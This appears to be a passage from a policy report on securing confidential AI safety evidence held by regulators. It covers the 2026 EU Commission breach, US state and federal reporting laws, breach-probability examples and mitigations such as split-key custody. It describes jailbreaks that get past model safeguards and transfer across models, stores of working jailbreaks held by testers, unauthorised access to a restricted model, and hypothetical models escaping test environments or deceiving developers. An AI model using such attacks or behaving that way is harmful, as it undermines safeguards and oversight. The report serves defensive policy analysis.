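A full answer to such questions would describe how a company's containment failed and which weaknesses remain, much as the chemical plants' assessments described gaps in fences and alarms. The companies may have grounds to withhold some of this information. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing before release outside the AI Office's authority.

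### The attack and the four weeks before its disclosure

The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it internally on 26 October after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It took several applications offline as a precaution. These included the staff systems for payslips, working time and medical reimbursements, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU Commission faces major data breach fears after cyberattack*, which cites Politico. The disruption lasted around ten days.

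The public learned of the attack on 19 November, four weeks after it was detected. Politico broke the story that morning and Regnier confirmed it the same day, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). "Indeed we can confirm that this was done with AI tools," he told reporters. He would not say which tool, who was responsible or whether the attack was over, and he knew of no ransom demand.

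Commission employees had complaints too, according to the headline of Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026). They had reason to worry because the affected systems held information about their pay and health. On 19 November, investigators were still assessing whether the attackers had compromised sensitive personal data, according to Euronews' *EU Commission hit by large-scale cyberattack with data leakage unknown* (2026).

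Regnier said that day that investigators had found no evidence of "a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole". This left open the possibility of a breach affecting some staff, or people outside the Commission. Press coverage soon dropped the qualification. *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reported the next day that the Commission had no evidence of a data breach.

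Three days later, on 23 November, the Commission announced a data leak. The attackers had taken personal data, including names and email addresses, from EU Academy, a website that offers courses on EU policies to people outside the institutions. Regnier did not say how many users were affected and said the exact scale of the leak was still under investigation, according to ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). His earlier statement had been literally true, because EU Academy's users are mostly not Commission staff, but anyone who had taken it as a general reassurance was proved wrong within a week. The OCC had also given an early reassurance, then announced worse news six weeks later.

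The Commission told EU Academy's users about the leak in a notice on the website instead of writing to each of them, according to *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στην Κομισιόν* ("Cyberattack on the Commission") (Παναγιωτοπούλου, 2026), a Greek report that draws partly on Politico. People who had finished a course and never returned to the site could easily have missed it. The Commission presumably still had their email addresses, since the attackers had copied them from its site. It may have feared that an unexpected email about a leak would look like fraud, but it does not seem to have given that reason.

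An unnamed EU official said the same day that the affair was not over. In an internal note, Virkkunen and the budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, warned staff to expect more temporary outages while technicians strengthened the systems.

### What is known about the AI Office's files

No public source reports that the attackers copied, opened or looked for the AI Office's files. The systems named so far handle staff administration and online courses, and neither is an obvious place to keep a model report. The attack came in the autumn, while the AI Office was collecting answers from developers, but the timing is not evidence of a connection.

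The Commission also does not appear to have said publicly that the AI Office's files are safe. It has not published which systems the attackers reached, when they got in or how. Without the entry date, outsiders cannot work out how long the attackers had been inside before they were detected, which at the OCC turned out to be 21 months. The EU Academy leak became public a month after the Commission had detected the attack, so later findings could still change what is known about the breach.

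Regnier said the Commission had informed the departments concerned. If the AI Office were one of them, it could have warned the developers, but none of them appears to have announced such a warning. By contrast, BioNTech disclosed the theft of its vaccine documents on the same day as the EMA. The developers' silence is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence, because a developer might prefer to keep quiet during an investigation, and many of the leading ones have no public shareholders they must inform.

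### ARTEX and faster attacks

On 4 November, two weeks before the Commission confirmed the attack, its cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, warned the public about an AI tool called ARTEX. CERT-EU helps more than 90 EU bodies prevent and respond to attacks. It described ARTEX as a penetration testing framework that several groups around the world had used without permission to automate their own campaigns.

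CERT-EU considered it "highly likely" that attackers had used ARTEX against the EU organisations it serves, according to ABC News, but did not confirm an attack on the Commission. The direct link between ARTEX and the October attack comes from an unnamed EU official, who told Politico that CERT-EU had identified the tool, The Brussels Times reports. This fits with Regnier's remark that the attackers used a publicly available tool, but the Commission has not confirmed that it was ARTEX.

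ARTEX looks for software flaws and for mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems. Software makers' patches don't correct wrong settings, so an organisation has to find those itself, and a large organisation has thousands of settings to check. A tool that tries them automatically makes it more likely that someone will find a server the organisation has forgotten. CERT-EU expects ARTEX's public availability to make attacks faster, more frequent and more likely to succeed.

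CERT-EU had already warned about the speed of attacks. Its *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites an estimate by Google that the mean time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first exploitation has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average start a week before the flaw is public. A few flaws that attackers had exploited secretly for months could greatly lower that average, so it doesn't prove that most attacks start so early. But a regulator that relies on installing patches promptly is in a worse position than it was a few years ago.

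Defenders can run the same kind of tool on their own systems before an attacker does. According to the Greek report, EU services have stepped up checks of their systems since the attack, partly using AI. These checks help only if the services can fix problems as fast as the tools find them.

### The Commission's other breaches in 2026

The October attack was at least the third on the Commission that year. In February, the Commission announced that attackers might have obtained some employees' names and mobile numbers from the system that manages its phones. A larger theft followed in March. CERT-EU (2026) published an unusually detailed account of it with the Commission's agreement.

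The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses. Someone had tampered with Trivy, and the Commission received the compromised version through its normal updates, so installing updates on time would not have protected it. On 19 March the attackers used the compromised version to steal a key to one of the Commission's accounts with Amazon's cloud service, which hosts many of the EU's public websites. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March and secured the key the next day.

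By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. ShinyHunters published it on 28 March, three months before the same group published the American insurance regulators' data. The data came from websites the Commission hosts for as many as 71 clients, 42 of them within the Commission and at least 29 elsewhere in the EU institutions. It included names, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files related to outgoing emails. Most of these were automatic notifications with little content, but some were replies to people who had written in, and might repeat what those people had sent. Confidential material had also accumulated at the OCC in copies of messages that nobody had meant to keep.

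The Commission said in March that the theft had not affected its internal systems, and CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved from the stolen account into others. No public source says that AI developers' submissions were among the published files.

The Commission seems to have detected both the March and October attacks itself, unlike the OCC and CISA, which did not detect theirs. It disclosed the March attack within three days of the first alerts, so habit or a lack of procedures is a less likely explanation for its four-week silence in the autumn. The October investigation may have been more difficult because the attack hit internal systems and was possibly still going on. An early announcement could also have revealed to the attackers what investigators knew.

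Attackers target the Commission's officials as well as its servers. An internal EU presentation from July lists attempts to take over senior officials' messaging accounts among the year's top threats, according to The Next Web's *EU officials were targeted on WhatsApp, an internal document shows* (2026). The presentation also counts eight "significant incidents" at EU institutions so far in 2026. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* gives nine for all of 2025 and 15 for 2024. Attackers got in through software flaws in seven of the nine, and two of those were zero-days.

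### What Article 78 requires

The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act covers trade secrets and source code. The article's second paragraph sets three duties that bear on a breach. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must protect that data with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

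The limits on collecting and keeping data go further than a promise of secrecy alone. A store of outdated files like CISA's would be hard to reconcile with those limits.

The wording leaves the AI Office a lot of discretion, though, because the Office decides what is strictly necessary. With a new technology, it can plausibly argue that it does not yet know which details will matter. An incident report from 2026 may help it judge a model released in 2028, so it could be years before the report is "no longer needed". Article 78 also specifies no security standard and sets no deadline for telling a developer that someone has stolen its submission. It gives AI developers no equivalent of even the American bank regulators' 72-hour promise, which has loopholes.

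Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/443, part of the Commission's general security rules, defines "sensitive non-classified information", which includes anything covered by professional secrecy. Only officials who need to know such information may receive it, and the Commission can mark it with handling instructions. Most developers' submissions would presumably fall into this category. It sits below the EU's classified levels, which carry much stricter requirements for staff and equipment.

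Under the Code of Practice, developers can send a model report through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. The channel appears to be EU SEND, a platform that the Commission's competition officials also use to exchange confidential files with companies. Such a platform protects a document mainly while it is being sent. After an official downloads a report, its safety depends on where the AI Office stores it, who can open it and how many copies they make. The Commission does not appear to have published those arrangements.

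More agencies may also see what developers submit. In talks with OpenAI about access to a model, Regnier named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's technology department as possible recipients, according to The Decoder, and said nobody had yet decided who would get it. Britain and the United States also have government bodies that test frontier models, so a developer may have to trust several governments with similar evidence.

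### How well the EU's security rules work

The EU's institutions have had binding cybersecurity rules only since January 2024, when *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841* (2023) took effect. Each institution must assess and act on its risks, adopt a security plan, and report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. In March the Commission reported the website theft the day after its first alerts. The deadline covers only reports to CERT-EU, so a company whose files were in the affected system has no right under it to be told within a day.

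The rules followed a 2022 audit by the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and management. The court found that the EU's institutions were not prepared enough for the threats they faced. It also warned that weaknesses in one body could expose others because they are closely connected, according to PSCE's *EU auditors warn against the lack of cybersecurity across EU bodies*. The auditors asked for binding rules and more resources for CERT-EU. The audit predates the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024.

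The newest general assessment is the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The board, made up of representatives of the institutions it oversees, reported that all of them had met every deadline that year. Meeting the deadlines is only weak evidence that the institutions could keep an attacker out. They graded their own security, and several struggled to fit their systems into the common scoring model. By 8 September 2025 they also had to take measures against the risks they had found, but they did not have to report specifically to the board on whether they had done so. The board plans to revise the scoring and is considering peer reviews, in which institutions would examine one another.

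Staffing is a more basic problem. An assessment cited by the board concluded that the EU institutions would need about 75% more cybersecurity staff by 2027, and the board conceded that this might be hard to achieve in the short term. Automated tools can attack at any time of day, but in 2025 CERT-EU was still piloting security monitoring outside office hours.

There appears to be no public independent audit of the rules since they took effect, and no public audit of how the AI Office stores developers' submissions. A developer answering one of the office's requests has to rely on Article 78 and the Commission's own assurances.

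## Whether AI evidence held by regulators is a new target

Several public bodies besides the EU's AI Office collect confidential evidence about frontier AI models. Three American states have passed laws that require reports from developers, British and US government testers examine models before release, and in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed two leading developers. A thief would have little use for most of what the states collect, but the testers, and probably the FTC, hold more valuable material.

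### What a thief could use

Evaluation evidence consists of the tests, results, methods and incident reports that a developer offers to show how dangerous or safe a model is. It ranges from documents on the developer's website to instructions that would let a reader misuse a model the same day. The table also covers access to the models, which government testers need.

| Material | Who would want it | How long it stays valuable |
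|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Nobody needs to steal them | No secrecy value |
| Summaries of test results | Competitors, journalists, investors | Usually until the developer releases the model and publishes its own summary |
| Detailed findings about unreleased models | Competitors, traders, foreign governments | Weeks or months for commercial use, longer if they explain how to bring out a dangerous ability |
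| Unfixed weaknesses in safeguards | Criminals, spies, anyone the model would otherwise refuse to help | Until the developer fixes them, which takes from a day to years |
| Secret test questions | The developers who will face the test | Until the tester replaces them |
| Incident reports | Competitors, people suing the developer, hackers | Until the facts are public and the developer has closed the gap |
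| Login details for a restricted model | Criminals, spies, curious outsiders | Until someone cancels them |
| Model weights | Foreign governments, competitors, criminals | Until freely available models are as good, and nobody can cancel a stolen copy |

An accident at Anthropic showed that findings about an unreleased model can be valuable. In March 2026 Fortune found a draft announcement of the company's Mythos model on a server that anyone could read. The draft described a large advance in the model's hacking ability, and shares in several cybersecurity companies fell the next day. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors by October. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, someone who reads an unpublished test result could profit from it much as traders did with stolen EDGAR filings.

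Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a "jailbreak" is an input that gets past them. A thief needs no special skill to use a jailbreak someone else has written. It can quickly become useless, though, if the developer fixes the flaw it relies on. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent within one business day of hearing about them from US government testers. But blocking one wording may leave the underlying trick usable. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that defeated the safeguards of freely downloadable models, and many of these strings also worked on closed models from other companies. A jailbreak stolen from one developer's file might therefore also work on its competitors' models.

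Test questions differ from the other evidence because the secret belongs to the tester. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a platform that grades models on data it does not share (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A developer that obtained such questions could train its model on the answers, much as KPMG used leaked lists to prepare for inspections. A leak can also spoil the test without anyone cheating, because questions that appear online can end up in the web text on which companies train their next models, and a good score then proves very little.

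### What California already receives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments for each new model. These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days.

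The summaries are probably the more valuable of the two, since they may cover models the public has never seen. But the state gets only the summaries, not the tests behind them. Developers may also black out parts of what they publish, and they keep the full version themselves for five years.

The incident reports are likely to be short and rare. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that escaped its test environment and broke into another company would not usually qualify unless somebody was hurt, the damage was enormous, or the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The hacking incidents that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic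 about in 2026 may therefore never have reached California's files.

The law requires the office to restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". It allows the office or the attorney general to share incident reports more widely, with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the exemption doesn't protect them from hackers, and each agency that receives a copy has to secure it.

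### What New York and Illinois will receive

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the state is not yet receiving these reports at the end of 2026. They will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers.

The Assembly's text of the final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's closely but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Its security wording is a little weaker, requiring New York's office to take "all reasonable precautions" where California's must take "all necessary" ones. New York's office may share the quarterly summaries as well as the incident reports with other government bodies. When it does, it "may consider" the risk to trade secrets and cybersecurity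 but does not have to.

The same text appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts the internal-use summaries from public records requests by citing section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. If the signed law has the same wording, someone seeking the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them.

Illinois, which passed SB 315 in 2026, will be the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty to publish a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The law also provides for summaries of internal-use risks every three months and incident reports within 72 hours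 (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

Illinois's audit rules keep the most sensitive material away from the state. The auditor sees unredacted documents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive only a redacted report, which the developer must also publish on its website. Stealing the state's copy would therefore reveal nothing that isn't already public. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor is a better target than the state, especially if a few firms end up auditing most developers.

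### What federal agencies hold

The main US testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has no power to demand evidence, and developers work with it voluntarily.

Some AI developers have given the centre a great deal of material. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had let the centre and its British counterpart test versions of its models ranging from fully protected to unprotected, and had shared details of how its safeguards worked and a record of known vulnerabilities. This includes several of the most valuable kinds of material in the table. Neither body appears to have published how long it keeps such material.

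The centre is small for this responsibility. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The budget is only a rough guide to its security, because the centre is part of NIST and may rely on NIST's systems. Two other details in the story matter more for confidentiality. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, so findings that would once have become public now stay secret and keep their value to a thief. Former officials also said that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, which may let more people see the findings.

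Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set a secret benchmark for hacking ability and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developers release them to selected partners. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether government testers use the models on the developers' servers or run copies on government servers, which would mean the government holds the weights.

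The FTC is different because it can compel companies to hand over documents. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

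Neither developer appears to have announced what it has handed over. A full response would probably reveal much more than a state incident report, because the demands cover internal documents, which could include engineers' accounts of what went wrong. The FTC has long experience of protecting companies' trade secrets in merger cases, but it probably has less experience with documents that could help someone get past a model's safeguards.

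*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, which tests models for several developers. Such an evaluator already holds evidence from competing companies in one place. If METR's files were obtained, the FTC would hold a second copy of that evidence.

There may soon be another source of incident reports. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group co-chaired by the FTC's chairman, announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the causes. It is unclear what legal force the requirement has or which agency will keep the reports.

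### What the UK institute holds

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Like the American centre, it depends on agreements with developers and cannot order them to cooperate. It has tested models from most of the leading Western companies, often before release.

The institute's records are probably among the most useful to a thief of any held outside the AI companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said it had found jailbreaks in every system it tested that worked across a wide range of harmful requests. In September 2025, OpenAI credited it with reporting more than a dozen weaknesses in the ChatGPT agent's defences. Developers fix many of these after the institute reports them. But testers normally need to write down an attack to show that it works and to check the fix, so the institute presumably has a collection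 of jailbreaks for competing companies' models, including some that nobody has fully fixed.

### Five developers and one regulator

A shared store changes the risk. Suppose that five developers each have a 5% chance per year of a breach that exposes their evaluation evidence, and that a regulator holding full copies from all five has the same chance of a breach that exposes all of it. The 5% figure is an illustration, because nobody has good data on how often either kind of organisation loses such files.

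A developer's evidence stays secret for the year only if neither the developer nor the regulator is breached. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the chance of exposure is 9.75%, nearly double the original 5%.

The effect on the group is much greater. Without the regulator, all five files leak in the same year only if five separate breaches occur, and the chance of that is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10 million. With the regulator's shared store, one breach is enough, so the chance is about 5%. The chance that at least one file leaks rises far less, from 22.6% to 26.5%.

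These results assume that the breaches are independent, which is doubtful. Developers use many of the same cloud services, software and contractors, so one attack could hit them all. If each developer's total risk is still 5%, but this includes a 1% chance of a shared failure that exposes all five, the chance of losing everything is about 1% without the regulator and about 6% with it. The regulator's copy still matters, but it raises the risk sixfold, compared with roughly 160,000-fold in the simple version, a figure that comes almost entirely from assuming independence.

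The other assumption is that a regulator and a developer are equally secure. In the next table, the developers' risk stays at 5%, breaches are again independent, and the regulator's risk varies.

| Regulator's yearly chance of a breach | Chance that a given developer's file leaks | Chance that all five leak |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator's copy | 5% | About 3 in 10 million |
| 1% | 5.95% | About 1% |
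| 5% | 9.75% | About 5% |
| 10% | 14.5% | About 10% |

A very secure regulator adds little to any one developer's risk. But the chance that all five files leak is almost exactly the regulator's own chance of a breach, however careful the developers are. If three regulators each held full copies and had a 5% risk of a breach, the chance that all five files leak would rise to about 14%.

Real breaches rarely expose every file, and a regulator rarely holds everything a developer knows, so the example is too pessimistic on both counts. It also ignores tampering, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

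### Whether a shared store attracts better attackers

The regulator's risk may also depend on how much evidence it holds. Breaking into a regulator that holds five developers' files need not take five times as much work as breaking into one developer, but the reward could be close to five times as large. A capable group might therefore spend months on a regulator when no single company's evidence would justify the effort.

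The EDGAR intrusion and the earlier newswire thefts support this argument, because in both schemes the thieves targeted systems that held many companies' secrets instead of attacking the companies one by one.

Other breaches of shared stores fit the argument less well. The intruders at the American insurance regulators' data store and the US store of chemical plant security plans used flaws that attackers were exploiting against many organisations at once, so they may not have set out to attack a regulator. Pooling probably wasn't what attracted them, though it did increase what they could have taken.

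Assessing the risk to AI evidence also requires comparing regulators with developers as targets. A foreign intelligence service that wants to catch up with the leading companies would get more from model weights and training methods, which the companies hold and regulators mostly do not. The regulator becomes the better target when its copy contains what the thief wants and its defences are weaker. Working jailbreaks meet the first condition, but redacted audit reports do not.

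### Developers and their contractors leak too

A regulator's security should be compared with the actual security of AI developers, which also sometimes fails. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had left a database open on the internet without a password. It contained users' conversations and secret access keys.

The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had posted an access key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to dozens of private models, some of them unreleased or made for SpaceX and Tesla. A security firm had warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April. That summer xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. The FDIC and KPMG cases involved similar behaviour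 by regulators' staff.

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice within a week in March 2026. Its draft announcement of Mythos became public, and then the company included source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, in a software release. It blamed human error both times.

Contractors are another weak point. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, which prepares training data, had kept project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some of the documents were marked confidential. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier.

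According to Bloomberg, a few unauthorised people used Mythos in April 2026, although Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. One of them had access through work for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly guessed where the model was hosted. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Government testers need similar access, which outsiders could exploit in a similar way.

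None of these leaks involved the weights of a leading model. They also don't establish whether developers leak more often than regulators. Companies generally have to announce thefts of personal data, but usually not the loss of a test report, so the public record probably misses many cases. The incidents do show that evidence is at substantial risk even when it stays with the developer. A regulator's copy adds to that risk, which is how the worked example treats it.

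### What researchers and developers argue

Developers have not generally opposed reporting on the ground that governments would lose their secrets. The online news digest Particle News reports in *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned that its audits could expose sensitive systems. The final law partly addresses that concern by giving the state a redacted report, though the auditor still needs the sensitive material. ABC News reports that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support, which suggests that the company does not consider sharing evidence with it too dangerous. But large developers have another reason to favour these arrangements, since a single strong federal tester might spare them from dealing with 50 states.

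Researchers have worried most about model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal them and advised developers to keep every copy on a small number of closely monitored systems. Sending the weights to a government would go against that advice unless the government's systems were at least as secure. This reasoning applies less strongly to test results, which are useful only if somebody outside the company can read them.

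Other researchers think the danger of leaks can become an excuse for giving outsiders too little access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only send questions to a model and read its answers will miss serious problems. They accepted that deeper access creates a security risk but thought developers and auditors could manage it. The argument is strong for unfixed weaknesses, since a regulator that never hears about them cannot judge whether a model is safe to release, but it does not require the regulator to keep a written copy of every working jailbreak after the developer has fixed the flaw.

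The federal plan raises a similar problem. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for dangerous models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres to check the assessments, and points out that they already have secure facilities and technical staff. If such a centre kept a full copy of the evidence and also had a 5% yearly risk, the chance that a given developer's file leaked would rise from 9.75% to about 14%. The extra check may well justify the added risk, particularly if the centre's facilities are more secure than the example assumes. But Liu's estimate of the proposal's drawbacks mentions only time and resources, and omits the risk of a leak from the centre.

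## How to secure AI safety evidence held by regulators

A regulator can reduce the risk of a large leak by keeping intruders out or by holding less information. Holding less is more dependable because it limits what a breach exposes even when the defences fail, but it leaves the regulator's staff with less to work from. Nearly every protective measure has a similar drawback. Regulators of nuclear plants, chemical weapons and industrial chemicals have used several of these measures for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how serious the drawbacks can be.

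### Collecting less and deleting it on time

Data minimisation protects against more kinds of loss than any other measure, because hackers, disloyal staff and clerical mistakes cannot expose a file that the regulator never received or has already deleted. The US government still held chemical plant security plans when an intruder reached the store six months after the programme behind it had lapsed.

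The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and commercial chemical plants to enforce the treaty that bans these weapons. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows it to require "only the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Inspection Documents and Records* (2026) sets a more practical test for inspectors, who must link each request to the particular items they are inspecting. A supervisor reviews the initial list of requests.

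An AI regulator could apply the same test. To judge whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons, officials need to know how many attacks the testers tried, how they chose them and how many worked. They usually don't need their own copy of the dangerous answers. The risk is that staff will leave out a detail that later matters, especially with a technology this new.

The SEC chose to have funds file their holdings later. A similar delay would help with test results that a developer is about to publish, but not with evidence that officials need before a model's release, or with an unfixed weakness, which a thief could still exploit after the delay.

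The Federal Records Act limits what US agencies can delete, because it requires them to preserve records of their decisions and destroy them only on an approved schedule. If the NRC withholds a record from a freedom of information request, it must also keep that record for six years after the refusal, even if the schedule would allow it to be destroyed sooner. A competitor could therefore make the NRC keep a sensitive file for longer by requesting it.

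Legal confidentiality can also expire while a regulator still holds the file. Most confidentiality claims for chemical data held by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now expire after ten years unless the company obtains an extension (J. J. Keller, *EPA publishes first round of expiring TSCA CBI claims*, 2026). Claims began to expire on 22 June 2026 (EPA, 2026). Once a claim expires, the agency can keep the file but no longer has to protect it.

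Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, but it sets no deadline. A regulator could set a deletion date for each kind of file before the first submission arrives, and require a senior official to justify any extension in writing. Without a date, someone has to decide that a file is no longer needed, and busy officials have little reason to do so.

### Reading the evidence at the developer

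In an on-site review, inspectors read material on the firm's premises or systems and take no copy. American bank regulators agreed in 2026 to consider it for banks' most sensitive files. The NRC has used it for much longer with reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams evaluate each plant against standards higher than the legal minimum. INPO officials argue that utilities would be less candid with the teams if the reports became public.

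Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) read a plant's report at the plant, and NRC managers can read reports at the Atlanta offices of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), under the NRC's 2007 *Memorandum of Agreement* with INPO. The agreement is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it when its duties require. One reason to avoid taking copies is that freedom of information law applies to documents the agency controls. Under the NRC's 2026 rules, a document an inspector views on a firm's network is not in the agency's possession unless the inspector downloads or prints it. Notes that transcribe a document count as a copy.

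The arrangement protected INPO's reports, but the reports may not have helped the NRC much. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found no evidence that the agency was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. But NRC staff could not name any occasion when they had used an evaluation report in their oversight. They told the auditors that the findings were very general and that inspectors already knew about any serious problem. That may be true, but NRC rules also forbade inspectors to base regulatory action on the reports.

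Inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not always read the reports from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1990 a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire to run at full power without reviewing certain INPO reports about its safety. That August the NRC told inspectors to read every INPO report on their plant and record that they had done so.

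The public also lost information. In about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved relief valves that workers had set incorrectly at three plants. The utilities knew about the problem, but people living near the plants had no public notice of it. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already covered the subject.

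An AI regulator could adopt the reading room without the ban on using what inspectors read there. The NRC's current rules for firms' own documents are a better model. Inspectors can look at most draft documents without keeping them. But if a draft drawing, for example, helps prove that a plant broke a wiring rule, the inspector must keep a copy, because the firm may not be able to produce that draft later.

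Another weakness of on-site review is that the developer may learn what interests the inspectors by logging the files they open. To prevent this, the developer could supply the documents on a separate computer whose logs only the regulator can read. On-site review would also make it slower to compare several developers, as it does with banks.

Regulators can also base inspectors at the firm full-time. The NRC's predecessor began posting inspectors at nuclear plants in 1974, and by 1981 every operating US plant had at least one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Evaluators based at an AI developer could watch staff run tests, including tests that never appear in a report, ask about failures the same day and read dangerous material without taking it off site. But they might come to sympathise with the people they work beside, or hope for a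 job at the developer, as some regulatory staff in the KPMG case hoped for jobs at KPMG. The NRC limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. An AI regulator would need a similar limit, and enough skilled evaluators to rotate them.

### Custody by an independent third party

A regulator that wants to be sure a file will survive, but does not want to hold a readable copy, could leave the file with an independent custodian, such as a research centre or an auditor. But a readable copy there would give thieves another target.

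Splitting the decryption key avoids much of this problem. The developer encrypts the file, gives it to the custodian and divides the key between the custodian and the regulator, so that neither part reveals anything without the other. Together, the custodian and the regulator can open the file even if the developer refuses to help or goes bankrupt.

Suppose again that each organisation has an independent 5% yearly chance of a breach. A thief can read the custodian's file only by breaching both the custodian and the regulator, which has a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05). Including the developer's own 5% risk, the chance that the file leaks is about 5.2%, compared with 9.75% when the regulator holds a readable copy. The chance that all five developers' files leak in the same year falls from about 5% to about 0.25%.

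Those figures are too favourable if the custodian and the regulator use the same software. They also apply only while the file stays encrypted, because once an official opens it, a readable copy exists on a computer that somebody else might control.

Using a custodian slows oversight because two organisations must agree before anyone can read the file. The custodian must also be independent of the developer, which is difficult if developers pay its fees. A custodian is better suited to evidence that a regulator may need in a dispute years later than to files that the regulator's staff read every week.

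### Isolated systems

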